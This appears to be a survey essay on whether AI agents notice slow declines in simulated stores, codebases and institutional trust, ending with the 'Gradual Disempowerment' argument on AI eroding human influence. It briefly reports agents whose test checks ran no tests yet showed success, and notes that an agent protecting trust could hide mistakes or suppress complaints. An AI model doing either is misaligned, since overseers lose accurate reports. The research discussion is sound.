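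In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), agents run an online store for a simulated year, choosing from 98,843 products based on real listings. Customers' experiences determine the store's rating, with recent orders counting for more, and the rating affects demand for everything the store sells. The agent can see the rating, but refunds and bad reviews arrive some time after the sale that caused them. The rating affects demand only through its number of stars, so it can slip gradually within one star level without reducing sales, then fall to a lower level and reduce demand for every product at once.

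In representative runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad outcomes to the product responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product on sale to observe it further, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds. After an early bad review reduced its store to three stars, Qwen3.7-Max changed the prices of 40 products to win back the rating.

Shi and colleagues ran eight models with two agent programs, ReAct and Hermes, and compared them with three people who had no experience selling online.

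| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Orders | Average store rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217.6 | 9,442 | 3.98 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59.5 | 1,929 | 3.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52.9 | 3,251 | 4.09 |
| Rule-based program | 24.5 | 1,605 | 3.76 |

The people earned more than four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol despite having a slightly lower rating, so damage to reputation can't explain the gap. They sold far more, and they acted in every decision period, twice a simulated day, throughout the year. With ReAct, the share of periods in which Qwen3.7-Max did anything useful fell from 68 percent in the first quarter to 23 percent in the last. As an agent checks its store less often, it will also take longer to notice a change, however well it reasons when it does check.

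Three runs show how a mistaken belief can cause or prolong a decline. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent concluded that removing weak products would direct more shoppers to the rest, which is false in this simulation. It stored the idea in memory and shrank its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. A Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that its store could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. A Qwen3.7-Max agent mistakenly believed the year would end on day 285 and stopped replacing products with 83 days left, which would have been sensible if the year had been about to end.

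### Looking at the evidence and using it

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents look for the relevant evidence at all. Agents manage a supermarket with 96 products and five possible suppliers for each. They can easily see suppliers' prices, but can judge quality only from returns and customer reviews. An agent that always buys from the cheapest supplier can increase its profit on each sale while customers gradually lose confidence in its products.

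Across all the runs, the agents chose the cheapest supplier 55.6 percent of the time and the best one 21.5 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from picking one of the five at random. The best supplier isn't necessarily the most profitable, but a comparison program that took quality into account had a return rate of 2 percent, against 6.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That program could read quality directly from the simulator, so the difference reflects the agents' lack of this information more than poor reasoning.

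Missing evidence explains some failures. Grok-4.3 never consulted all the important kinds of information before an order or price change, and its store failed after 58 days. GPT-5.5 did so 97 percent of the time and survived the full 180 days, but its net worth fell from 30,000 to about 24,000, while the comparison program reached about 132,000. GPT-5.5 returned to a product within seven days of acting on it only 44 percent of the time. It gathered the evidence but often didn't use it well or check the results of its decisions. These figures come from each model's best run, so typical behaviour was probably worse.

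Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 is a simpler test in which agents run a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent faces dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700, while Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000. The benchmark is less suited to studying slow erosion because much of the feedback is quick. An agent that sets a bad price sees sales drop the next day, as He and colleagues point out.

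### What a final balance leaves out

An agent's final balance depends on more than whether it detects a decline. An agent can notice a decline at once but lack the money to respond, or miss it and still get rich from a good initial choice. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) show that the final balance is also a poor guide to how an agent treats its customers. They ran 15 models ten times each as managers of an international trading shop. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished first, with an average of $188,488, but turned only 57 percent of customer inquiries into sales. Opus 4.8 converted 84 percent, more than any other model, but finished well behind.

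A direct measure would record three times in each run: when a hidden decline begins, when the agent first mentions it in writing, and when the agent first responds to it. This gives two delays:

$$D_{\text{mention}} = t_{\text{mention}} - t_{\text{onset}}, \qquad D_{\text{response}} = t_{\text{response}} - t_{\text{mention}}$$

To use YC-Bench as an example, Grok would mention the problem after a short delay but might never respond to it, while Gemini 3 Flash might never mention it. An agent can also respond without writing anything down, and experimenters should count those runs separately.

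No published business simulation appears to report these delays, though most of the components needed to measure them exist. The experimenter would control when the decline begins, for example by making one customer group's expectations start to rise on a randomly chosen day. The total rise should stay the same across runs while its speed varies, as in the test of drift speed suggested earlier. The decline should also begin early enough for a response to improve the results.

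An agent that writes "customers may be losing interest" every week would have a delay close to zero, so the test also has to count false alarms. Pan and colleagues built a tool that makes this practical by saving the complete state of a simulation, including the agent's context and files, and restarting it as many times as needed. An experimenter could save a company just before the decline starts and continue it many times with the decline and many times without it. People who judge the notes shouldn't know which runs contain the decline, and they should accept a mention only if it names the right quantity and direction of change. A rise in development spending would count as a response only if it is larger or more frequent than in the runs without a decline.

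Running CUSUM on the same database would show how much of the delay comes from noise in the data. In the earlier example of shrinking margins, CUSUM needs about five months, so if an agent first mentions the problem in month eight, about three months of the delay come from its own monitoring. If the agent never mentions the decline, its delay should be recorded as longer than the run. Leaving these runs out would make the worst agents look fast, since only their quickest detections would remain.

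Asking the agent every week whether customers are satisfied would give a clearer record, but it would also remind the agent to check. The four-week cash forecasts in CEO-Bench avoid this problem because they don't mention customers. If an agent starts forecasting less cash in runs with a decline than in runs without one, while actual cash is still the same in both, it has taken the decline into account even if it never wrote about it.

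## Coding agents and the code they inherit from themselves

Coding tasks are usually judged by tests of whether the program gives the right output. How easy the next change will be depends on things these tests don't measure, such as whether the code for one job is all in one place. The structure of the code is therefore a supporting condition. Anyone can measure it exactly at every step, whereas a company has to infer its customers' goodwill. If the project keeps its old versions, an agent also has a complete baseline.

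Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that a hasty change creates later. The principal is the work of fixing the change, and the interest is the extra effort that later tasks take until someone fixes it. Technical debt is a slow variable because each task adds little to it and the next task still gets done.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with similar projects that didn't. The projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 percent and the code's complexity by 41 percent, and both stayed high. The researchers estimate that this build-up slowed later work. The agents date from 2024 and early 2025, and people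 worked alongside them, so the study is weak evidence of what today's agents do alone.

### How code erodes as an agent extends it

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems with a total of 196 steps, called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, an agent builds a program from a written specification, and at each later one it has to extend that program to meet a new specification. It starts each checkpoint without the earlier conversation and keeps only its files. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files and later requires support for five more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later.

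The erosion score measures how much of a program's complexity sits in overly complex functions. A function is a named block of code, and its cyclomatic complexity C is the number of points where the code can branch, plus one. With L for the function's length in lines,

$$\text{mass} = C\sqrt{L}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\text{total mass of functions with } C > 10}{\text{total mass of all functions}}$$

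Suppose a program has three functions with complexities of 12, 6 and 4 and lengths of 36, 25 and 16 lines. Their masses are 72, 30 and 16, so erosion is 72/118, or 0.61. A new feature needs six more branches and 28 more lines. If the agent adds them to the largest function, that function's mass grows to 144 and erosion rises to 0.76. If the agent writes a separate function instead, erosion falls to 0.46.

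A second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or repetitive:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are duplicates or that an automated checker flags for matching any of 137 wasteful patterns. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 40 duplicates, and 15 lines are both, its verbosity is 75/200, or 0.375.

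Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose at every checkpoint, from 13 to 92. By the end, the function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 versions from each project's history.

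| | Agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The rates of increase are hard to compare because the steps differ. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a step for an open-source project is the gap between two sampled versions, often of a mature program. The difference in average level is more convincing, although projects that people still maintain may be tidier than most human code.

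These results don't show that agents can't detect the decline. Orlanski and colleagues withheld the quality scores from the agents. The standard instructions told the agent to meet the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." The first prompt didn't mention later checkpoints, so the agent had no stated reason to prepare for them. Any of the agents could have measured the complexity of its own code, but only if it thought to do so.

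### Advice and measurements

One alternative prompt told agents to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting and other bad habits. The code started out better, and GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but quality still generally declined at about the same rate from checkpoint to checkpoint. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over the run. The prompt also reduced the share of checkpoints at which GPT 5.5 passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent.

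General requests to tidy up may not help much later on either. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that when users repeatedly asked agents to refactor (restructure code without changing what it does), most of the results were ordinary edits, and only 7 to 21 percent, depending on the model, were recognised refactoring operations. The agents also added more code than they removed.

Measurements limited erosion much better than advice alone. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. Whenever an agent changed its code, a program measured the changed functions and listed those with a complexity above 6. A comparison group received the same refactoring advice without the measurements. The table gives erosion at the end of the run. The first column is approximate because the comparisons didn't all cover the same problems.

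| Model | No message | Advice only | Advice and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.63 | 0.43 | less than 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.53 | less than 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 | less than 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.70 | less than 0.01 |

When the agents received measurements, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so they kept it from rising as well as lowering its starting level. Newer models evidently still write eroded code without feedback. However, these are smaller, cheaper models, and there is little evidence about the strongest ones. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes no models newer than GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7.

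The agents revised about nine in ten of the functions on the list, which suggests that they could and would fix the problem once a program had found it. But the message also set a target of 6, which the advice alone didn't mention. Chapados and colleagues did not test the target without the measurements, so some of the improvement may come from having a clear limit.

Some of the improvement also comes from how the score is calculated. In the earlier example, the function that grew to a complexity of 18 has 17 branches. Splitting it into functions with 8 and 9 branches would reduce erosion to zero without removing any branches. Chapados and colleagues recalculated the scores, counting each function used in only one place as part of the function that called it. For three of the models, only 8 to 18 percent of the improvement remained. Those models' programs did become somewhat simpler, with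 14 to 21 percent fewer branches overall.

### The same task from two starting points

A decline in the code's structure matters to the agent's goal only if it makes later tasks harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from their own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

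Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. When success also required passing all the tests from earlier tasks, the gap was 14.0 points. On the first task, where the starting code was identical in both conditions, the success rate was 1.8 points higher in the own-code condition.

Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own code passed all the earlier tests before the new task began. The last two columns give the share of tasks after which the new tests and all the earlier ones passed.

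| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | From developers' code | From agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The disadvantage disappears when the inherited code works. Pan and colleagues excluded cases where the agent had already solved the next task by accident, or where they couldn't tell whether it had. In the remaining cases, agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1). The researchers conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly failing tests rather than code that is harder to change.

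Most of these failures probably happened in one step rather than gradually. On average, agents solved 43 percent of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks began from code that had never met the first specification. One run of the right test would reveal a failure of this kind.

The split may also hide some harm from poor structure. If an agent's clumsy first change causes it to fail the second task, the comparison counts its starting code for the third task as failing an earlier test, even though poor structure caused that failure.

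### What the disagreement turns on

SlopCodeBench shows that the structure of agents' code gets worse, while SWE-Maintain shows that, over two or three small tasks, an agent can build on its own working code about as easily as on the developers' code. These results seem to conflict on whether agents build up technical debt, but the two papers measure different things.

Agents inherit far more of their own code in SlopCodeBench, where the agent writes the whole program, than in SWE-Maintain, where it has made at most two changes before the final task. The developers' versions of such changes had a median length of 17 lines, and the projects had a median length of 1,744 lines. If the agents' changes were about as long, the agents had written only about 2 percent of a typical project. A slow variable can shift little over two changes, so the SWE-Maintain result can't rule out harm after 50 or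 500.

Project size probably matters too. Good structure helps most when a programmer has to change one part without reading the rest, but a current model can read a 1,744-line program, perhaps 20,000 tokens, in full. The programs in SlopCodeBench are far smaller than the codebases companies maintain.

Even in SlopCodeBench, though, erosion has almost no correlation (−0.018) with the share of tests passed at the next checkpoint. Chapados and colleagues found that almost eliminating erosion didn't measurably change the share of hidden tests that the final programs passed. In SWE-Maintain, none of six measured properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, predicted whether it would hinder the next task, although only 36 tasks were clearly hindered. So an agent that tracked its erosion score would detect a real change in its code, but nobody has yet shown that this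 change threatens its ability to complete later tasks.

The best evidence that working agent code can still make later tasks harder comes from Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed function bodies from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed all the existing tests, then gave an agent a further task on either the rewritten or the original code. The success rate was lower on the agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

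Standard measures of complexity mostly didn't explain the difference. A better predictor was whether the rewrite had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors, for example by returning an empty value where the original reported an error. Such changes nearly doubled the odds that only the version built on human code would succeed. But the tests for the second task were written for projects containing the developers' code, so some of these failures may reflect a mismatch with the developers' conventions rather than code that is harder to change.

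This result conflicts with SWE-Maintain less than it seems to. Patel and colleagues measured success on the second task, which fell by an average of about 4 points for bug fixes, the most common type. The closest equivalent in SWE-Maintain is success on the new task alone. On that measure, agents with working inherited code did 1.1 points worse (interval for the difference, −3.8 to 1.6). A loss of 3 points would be consistent with both experiments.

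### Old tests as a fixed baseline

A test records what the program was supposed to do when someone wrote the test. It doesn't drift as the code changes, so it provides a fixed baseline with almost no noise. An agent that reruns every old test after each task can catch a broken feature while it still knows which change broke it. Pan and colleagues recommend this, although the agents in SWE-Maintain couldn't do it because the tests were hidden from them.

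The check is usually quick. When Chapados and colleagues reran the agents' own tests after each change, it typically took about half a second in one benchmark, but 10 to 17 seconds on SlopCodeBench, which added a third or more to the time the model needed. Running the tests once per task would take far less time.

Old tests can catch only the failures someone thought to test for. An agent that misreads a specification will probably write tests with the same mistake. One agent in SWE-Maintain split text into lines in a way that lost the line endings, then reused the faulty approach in the next task and failed that too. In another project, an agent updated old Python code only in the places its task exercised, while the developers had fixed the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for two tasks. Then code from later in the project's history relied on the developers' more general fix,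 and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version.

The check can also fail without anyone noticing. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied a project whose instructions for agents gave an outdated test command. Agents used that command in 78 of 80 runs. It found no tests, but the computer often reported success because the agents passed the command's output through another program. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its bug fix ran no tests. An agent should therefore check how many tests ran as well as whether any failed.

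The agents generally recovered and fixed the bug, but none corrected the instructions. The outdated line led Sonnet to take about two extra actions per run. If correcting it took three actions, the correction would save more actions than it used by the second later session. However, each session was judged only on its own bug, so the agent had nothing to gain from making later sessions easier.

### Effort before failure

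In the fishery, the effort needed for a constant catch rises long before the catch falls, and code may behave similarly. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made a clean and a messy version of each of six projects, with both versions behaving the same way. In one pair, the messy version had 27 rule violations per thousand lines and the clean one had 0.6. Across 660 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed about as many tests on either version, but it used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens on the clean code and returned to files it had already edited 34 percent less often. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding such violations.

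An agent can't detect erosion just by watching its costs rise, because larger programs also take more effort to read. In SlopCodeBench, the cost per checkpoint more than doubled from first to last, but a checkpoint's cost correlated more strongly with the program's length at the previous checkpoint (0.50) than with its erosion there (0.17).

Unlike a fish stock, a codebase can be copied. A maintainer could give the same model the same small task each month on a copy of the current code, and compare the effort with what the task takes on the original version. This would measure how easy the code is to change without relying on a complexity score. Detecting a small difference would take many runs. If token use had a standard deviation of 30 percent of the mean, an 8 percent difference would reach two standard errors only after about 110 runs on each version.

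## Trust in institutions

An agent cannot measure people's trust in a court, a tax office or a health service exactly, or try out changes on a copy, as it can with the structure of its code. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to decide claims and scores it on how many it closes each week. The agent also needs claimants to report their income honestly and accept decisions that go against them, which people do more readily when they trust the office. Trust is therefore a supporting condition that the weekly count does not measure.

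Institutional trust is a person's expectation that an institution will do its job competently and fairly when that person can't check. Trustworthiness is whether the institution does so. An office that hides its mistakes can keep people's trust for a while without deserving it, so an agent told only to protect trust has a reason to hide mistakes.

Researchers mostly measure trust with surveys. Respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, say how often they think they can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. Other surveys measure trust in each institution separately. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,377 surveys from 143 countries, covering six institutions between 1958 and 2019. It found that trust in representative institutions, such as parliaments, had generally declined in recent decades,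 while trust in institutions that carry out policy, such as the police, had been stable or rising. An agent that tracked only the average of the six could miss the decline.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. People rated how news about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers, and they rated the effect of bad news as much larger than that of good news. Because they were reacting to imagined events, the study did not measure how trust changes over time.

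If the asymmetry holds, an agent can do well on most cases and still erode trust. Suppose each well-handled claim raises trust by g, each badly handled one lowers it by b, and a share p goes badly. Trust falls when

$$p > \frac{g}{g+b}$$

If a bad experience counts five times as much as a good one, trust falls when an agent handles more than one claim in six badly. An agent that handles 90 percent of claims well therefore builds trust, while one that handles 80 percent well erodes it. A manager who sees only the success rates might consider both acceptable.

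Later surveys found that people's existing views also affect how they respond to good and bad news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, and again bad news had more effect than good. Most of this difference arose because people with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events to fit those views, and more people opposed it than supported it. But bad news also had more effect among people with intermediate views. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries, likewise found that people's initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad.

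Firm supporters may keep trusting an institution long after undecided people begin to doubt it, so an agent would probably see a decline in trust sooner by tracking undecided people separately.

### How trust can collapse suddenly

Trust can also fall quickly. In the American National Election Studies, the share of people who trusted the federal government always or most of the time fell from about three quarters in 1964 to 53 percent in 1972, or roughly 3 points a year. By 1974, after the Watergate scandal, it was 36 percent.

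A scandal is one cause of a sudden fall, but conformity can produce one without any dramatic event. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, use a simple model in which each person is either content (−1) or wants change (+1). The average attitude A follows

$$A_t = \tanh(P + cA_{t-1} + \sigma\,\xi_t)$$

P is how serious people think their problems are, c is the pressure to agree with others, and the last term adds random shocks. If c is at most 1, attitudes change smoothly as problems get worse. With c = 2 and no shocks, a society that starts out content settles at these levels:

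| Seriousness of problems (P) | Share who want change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.53 | 13% |
| 0.54 | 99% |

An agent that polled this model society would find at least 85 percent of people content until the tipping point. It would learn more by asking how serious people think their problems are, because those answers change steadily. Scheffer and colleagues did not fit the model to measured attitudes, so it shows only what could happen.

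### How many polls a slow decline takes

A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people in which about half express trust has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If an agent fits a straight line to n yearly polls, each with a standard error s, the estimated yearly change has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

With five polls, the standard error of the estimated yearly change in trust is about half a point, so a fall of 1 point a year equals two standard errors. A fall of 0.3 points a year takes about eleven polls to reach that threshold. Even when the true fall equals two standard errors, chance would push the estimate below the threshold about half the time.

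Real opinion also swings from year to year with elections, scandals and the economy. Suppose these swings have a standard deviation of 3 points and are independent from one year to the next.

| Fall per year | 1,000 people, sampling error only | 1,000 people, with yearly swings | 10,000 people, with yearly swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 polls | 9 polls | 8 polls |
| 0.3 points | 11 polls | 19 polls | 17 polls |

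Interviewing ten times as many people reveals a slow decline in trust only a year or two sooner, because a bigger sample doesn't reduce the swings in public mood. If a good or bad mood lasts several years, detection takes even longer. Polling more often helps only if the swings fade between polls. While the decline goes undetected, an AI agent in a benefits office may be deciding thousands of claims a week.

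### One agent's share of the damage

Polls can show that trust is falling without showing who caused the fall. Suppose trust in public services falls by 1 point a year and one agent is responsible for a hundredth of that. Even if sampling error were the only source of noise, the agent would need more than a hundred yearly polls to detect its own contribution of 0.01 points a year. Every agent involved could correctly conclude that changing its own behaviour would make no visible difference. If the agents are copies of one model, though, the developer can change them all at once.

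Comparing two groups of claimants would work better than tracking trust over time. The office could assign claims at random to the agent or to human staff, then survey both groups. With about 800 people in each group, a 5-point difference in trust would reach two standard errors. The surveys would still miss the effect on people who never dealt with the agent but heard about it from others.

The agent's own behaviour can also distort the data. Suppose 60 percent of claimants trust the office, and half of all claimants answer its surveys, regardless of trust. The survey correctly shows 60 percent. Trust then falls to 50 percent, and claimants who distrust the office become less willing to reply, so only 30 percent of them answer. The survey now shows 62.5 percent. Similarly, if the agent made complaints harder to file, the number of complaints would fall while dissatisfaction grew. Both distortions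 can occur without any intent to deceive. The office can guard against them by tracking who stops responding and having someone other than the agent run the survey.

### Felled trees and the Pueblo

Societies that collapsed long ago offer complete records of decline, but no surveys of their members' attitudes. Scheffer and colleagues studied Pueblo farmers who lived in what is now the southwestern United States between about 500 and 1300. The outermost ring of a roof beam can show the year the tree was cut down. The researchers used the number of trees cut each year as a measure of building, and assumed that fluctuations in building partly reflected people's attitudes to their way of life.

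Construction rose and collapsed several times, and the collapses roughly coincided with changes in architecture, pottery and settlement. Scheffer and colleagues removed the slow trend from each period and calculated two early-warning statistics, autocorrelation and variance, over moving windows of 20 or 60 years. Autocorrelation rose before four of the five transformations. When they compared this with 1,000 randomised versions of each record, the probability of the pattern arising by chance was 0.0038. Bad harvests alone did not explain the collapses, since many poor years for maize passed without one.

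The exception was the most dramatic case, in the late 1200s, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region entirely. Neither statistic had risen steadily beforehand. Scheffer and colleagues attribute this departure to outside causes, including a worsening climate, but they note that the last period was short and its data were noisy.

Falling trust may not explain the four positive results, for several reasons. Scheffer and colleagues chose periods that ended in collapse and identified the start of each collapse by eye. Boettiger and Hastings had warned that choosing only collapses can create false warning signs, and that any cut-off date before a collapse is arbitrary without a model of the process. The randomised records don't remove the bias from choosing only collapses, because they contain no Pueblo societies that carried on unchanged.

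Growth in building could also raise both variance and autocorrelation. The random variation in a count usually increases with its average. By chance alone, a count that averages 4 trees a year typically varies by about 2, and one that averages 100 varies by about 10. Chance variation also becomes smaller relative to the average, so lasting ups and downs stand out more and autocorrelation rises. Scheffer and colleagues looked for warning signs while building was increasing, and subtracting the trend removes neither effect.

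The tree-ring record may be misleading. Nash (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Seductively Large Tree-Ring Date Distributions*, criticises the compilation of 29,311 dates that the Pueblo study used. In a smaller collection from the same archive, one ceremonial room supplied 75 of the 109 dates from the 1050s for the northern Four Corners outside Mesa Verde National Park. In 1974, after a major project had excavated early villages in the park, the largest cluster of dates there was in the 800s. By 2013, after archaeologists had sampled the cliff dwellings intensively, the largest cluster was in the 1200s. Peaks in the record therefore partly reflect where archaeologists dug. Nash doesn't test the early-warning statistics, so how much this bias affects them is unknown.

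Researchers have found similar warning signs before population collapses in Neolithic Europe, but those results rely on counts of radiocarbon dates. Carleton and Groucutt argue in *Sum things are not what they seem* that such counts have serious and underappreciated problems as a record of past populations.

### Other tests of the Pueblo record

In *Learning from the past* (2024), Ma, Zeng and colleagues tested the same statistics on twelve past transitions, including three from the Pueblo record, with the rest being losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean and the ends of ice ages. Variance rose before nine of the twelve and autocorrelation before seven. They also trained a classifier on artificial records that imitated earlier transitions, and its estimate of the danger rose before all twelve. But they labelled the first half of each interval between transitions as safe and the second half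 as dangerous. The classifier was never given a long period that didn't end in a transition, so it may have learned to tell early years from late ones.

In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) compared Mesa Verde, where violence increased and everyone left, with Zuni, where people stayed and moved within a generation into large planned towns, with no sign of violence beforehand. Using surveys of more than 2,500 dwellings, they found that settlements became more varied in size before both changes. Public buildings, which they used to gauge the variety of religious and political institutions, became more varied only at Mesa Verde.

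An alarm based on settlement size would therefore have sounded in both places. Public buildings distinguished the two, but two cases can't show that they would do so elsewhere. The tree-ring study, by contrast, found no warning before the final departure, so whether a warning appears may depend on what is measured. Global Tipping Points (2023) calls for independent evidence that a system has a tipping point before anyone uses these statistics to warn of one. An agent monitoring a modern court or health service would rarely have such evidence.

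### Voting on a known shortage

A group that recognises a threat still has to agree on what to do. Rehm tested this in the shrinking-lake version of the GovSim fishing game, published in September 2026. Five agents each need 7 units of fish a round. With self-government, they can propose laws, written as short computer programs. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the agents its immediate effects. If a majority approves the law, the program enforces it in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member.

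The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. A run counted as a success even if the group had expelled members.

| Final capacity of the lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no decline) | 52.5% | 75% |
| 65 | 5% | 5% |
| 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws appeared to help when fish were plentiful, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Laws made almost no difference when the lake shrank.

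The agents proposed drastic remedies but rarely passed them. Of all proposals, 17 percent had a preview that named someone to expel, and only 1.6 percent of those passed, compared with 35 percent of proposals to limit catches. In the harshest condition, one of the 91 proposals to expel two or more named members passed.

Rehm then had the models vote thousands of times on fixed proposals, changing only the information on the ballot. Explaining the shortage of fish had little effect on their willingness to expel another agent, which suggests that ignorance of the shortage wasn't the main obstacle. The share of votes in favour was 8 percent when the preview named an agent who would be expelled at once, and 55 percent when the same law would expel someone only in a later crisis and the preview showed no victim. Most voters mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had understood the law.

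Refusing to expel a member is not necessarily a mistake, even if the scoring treats it as one, so a less painful remedy better tests whether agents can act on a threat. In one variation, the community began with 100 units in a shared treasury. At the lake's lowest capacity, five agents need 7 more units a round than they can sustainably catch, or 84 over the whole game. The treasury could therefore have fed everyone if the agents had fished sustainably and passed a law to share it out. The success rate rose from 2.5 percent to only 27.5 percent.

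Extended reasoning also raised success to 27.5 percent, and every success came from reducing the number of members. All seven groups that first expelled someone in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later. The number of runs is small, and groups that act early may be healthier to begin with. Still, the results suggest agreeing on a response before a crisis, when nobody yet knows who will lose out.

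The experiment tests how a group responds to a shortage. Rehm did not measure the agents' trust in their institutions or when they first noticed the lake shrinking, so it remains unclear whether agents would detect a slow loss of trust.

### Gradual disempowerment

An institution can also stop serving people while they continue to trust it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions will need people less and face less pressure to treat them well. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. A company might replace staff with AI to keep up with competitors, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because AI is faster. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they could permanently remove people's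 influence.

The usual safeguards might not stop the process, because a loss of influence in one area can spread to others. For example, if people lose their wages, the state could support them by taxing AI companies. Citizens would then depend more on the state, which would depend less on their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Familiar measures could look healthy throughout a slow erosion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future with fast economic growth, less crime and better public services, in which citizens have little say. In a simple model they present, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before it is complete. An agent that tracked wages would see an improvement as the danger grew. Trust polls might mislead it too, since people can trust an efficient office they have no control over.

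Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking influence more directly, through measures such as AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. They acknowledge that there is often no external standard for judging how well an institution serves people. It is also unclear what level of any measure should cause alarm, and they list finding these thresholds as an open research problem.

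One objection is that people might use AI advisers to understand complex institutions and defend their own interests, offsetting some of the influence they lose as workers. Kulveit and colleagues include such advisers among their proposed remedies, but they doubt that making each AI system follow its user's wishes would be enough. Another objection is that voters could slow the process by requiring humans to make decisions, though countries or companies that did so might fall behind others.

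The historical evidence is also disputed. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens. But a 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state no longer depends on its taxpayers. However, Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns a future in which a state might not.
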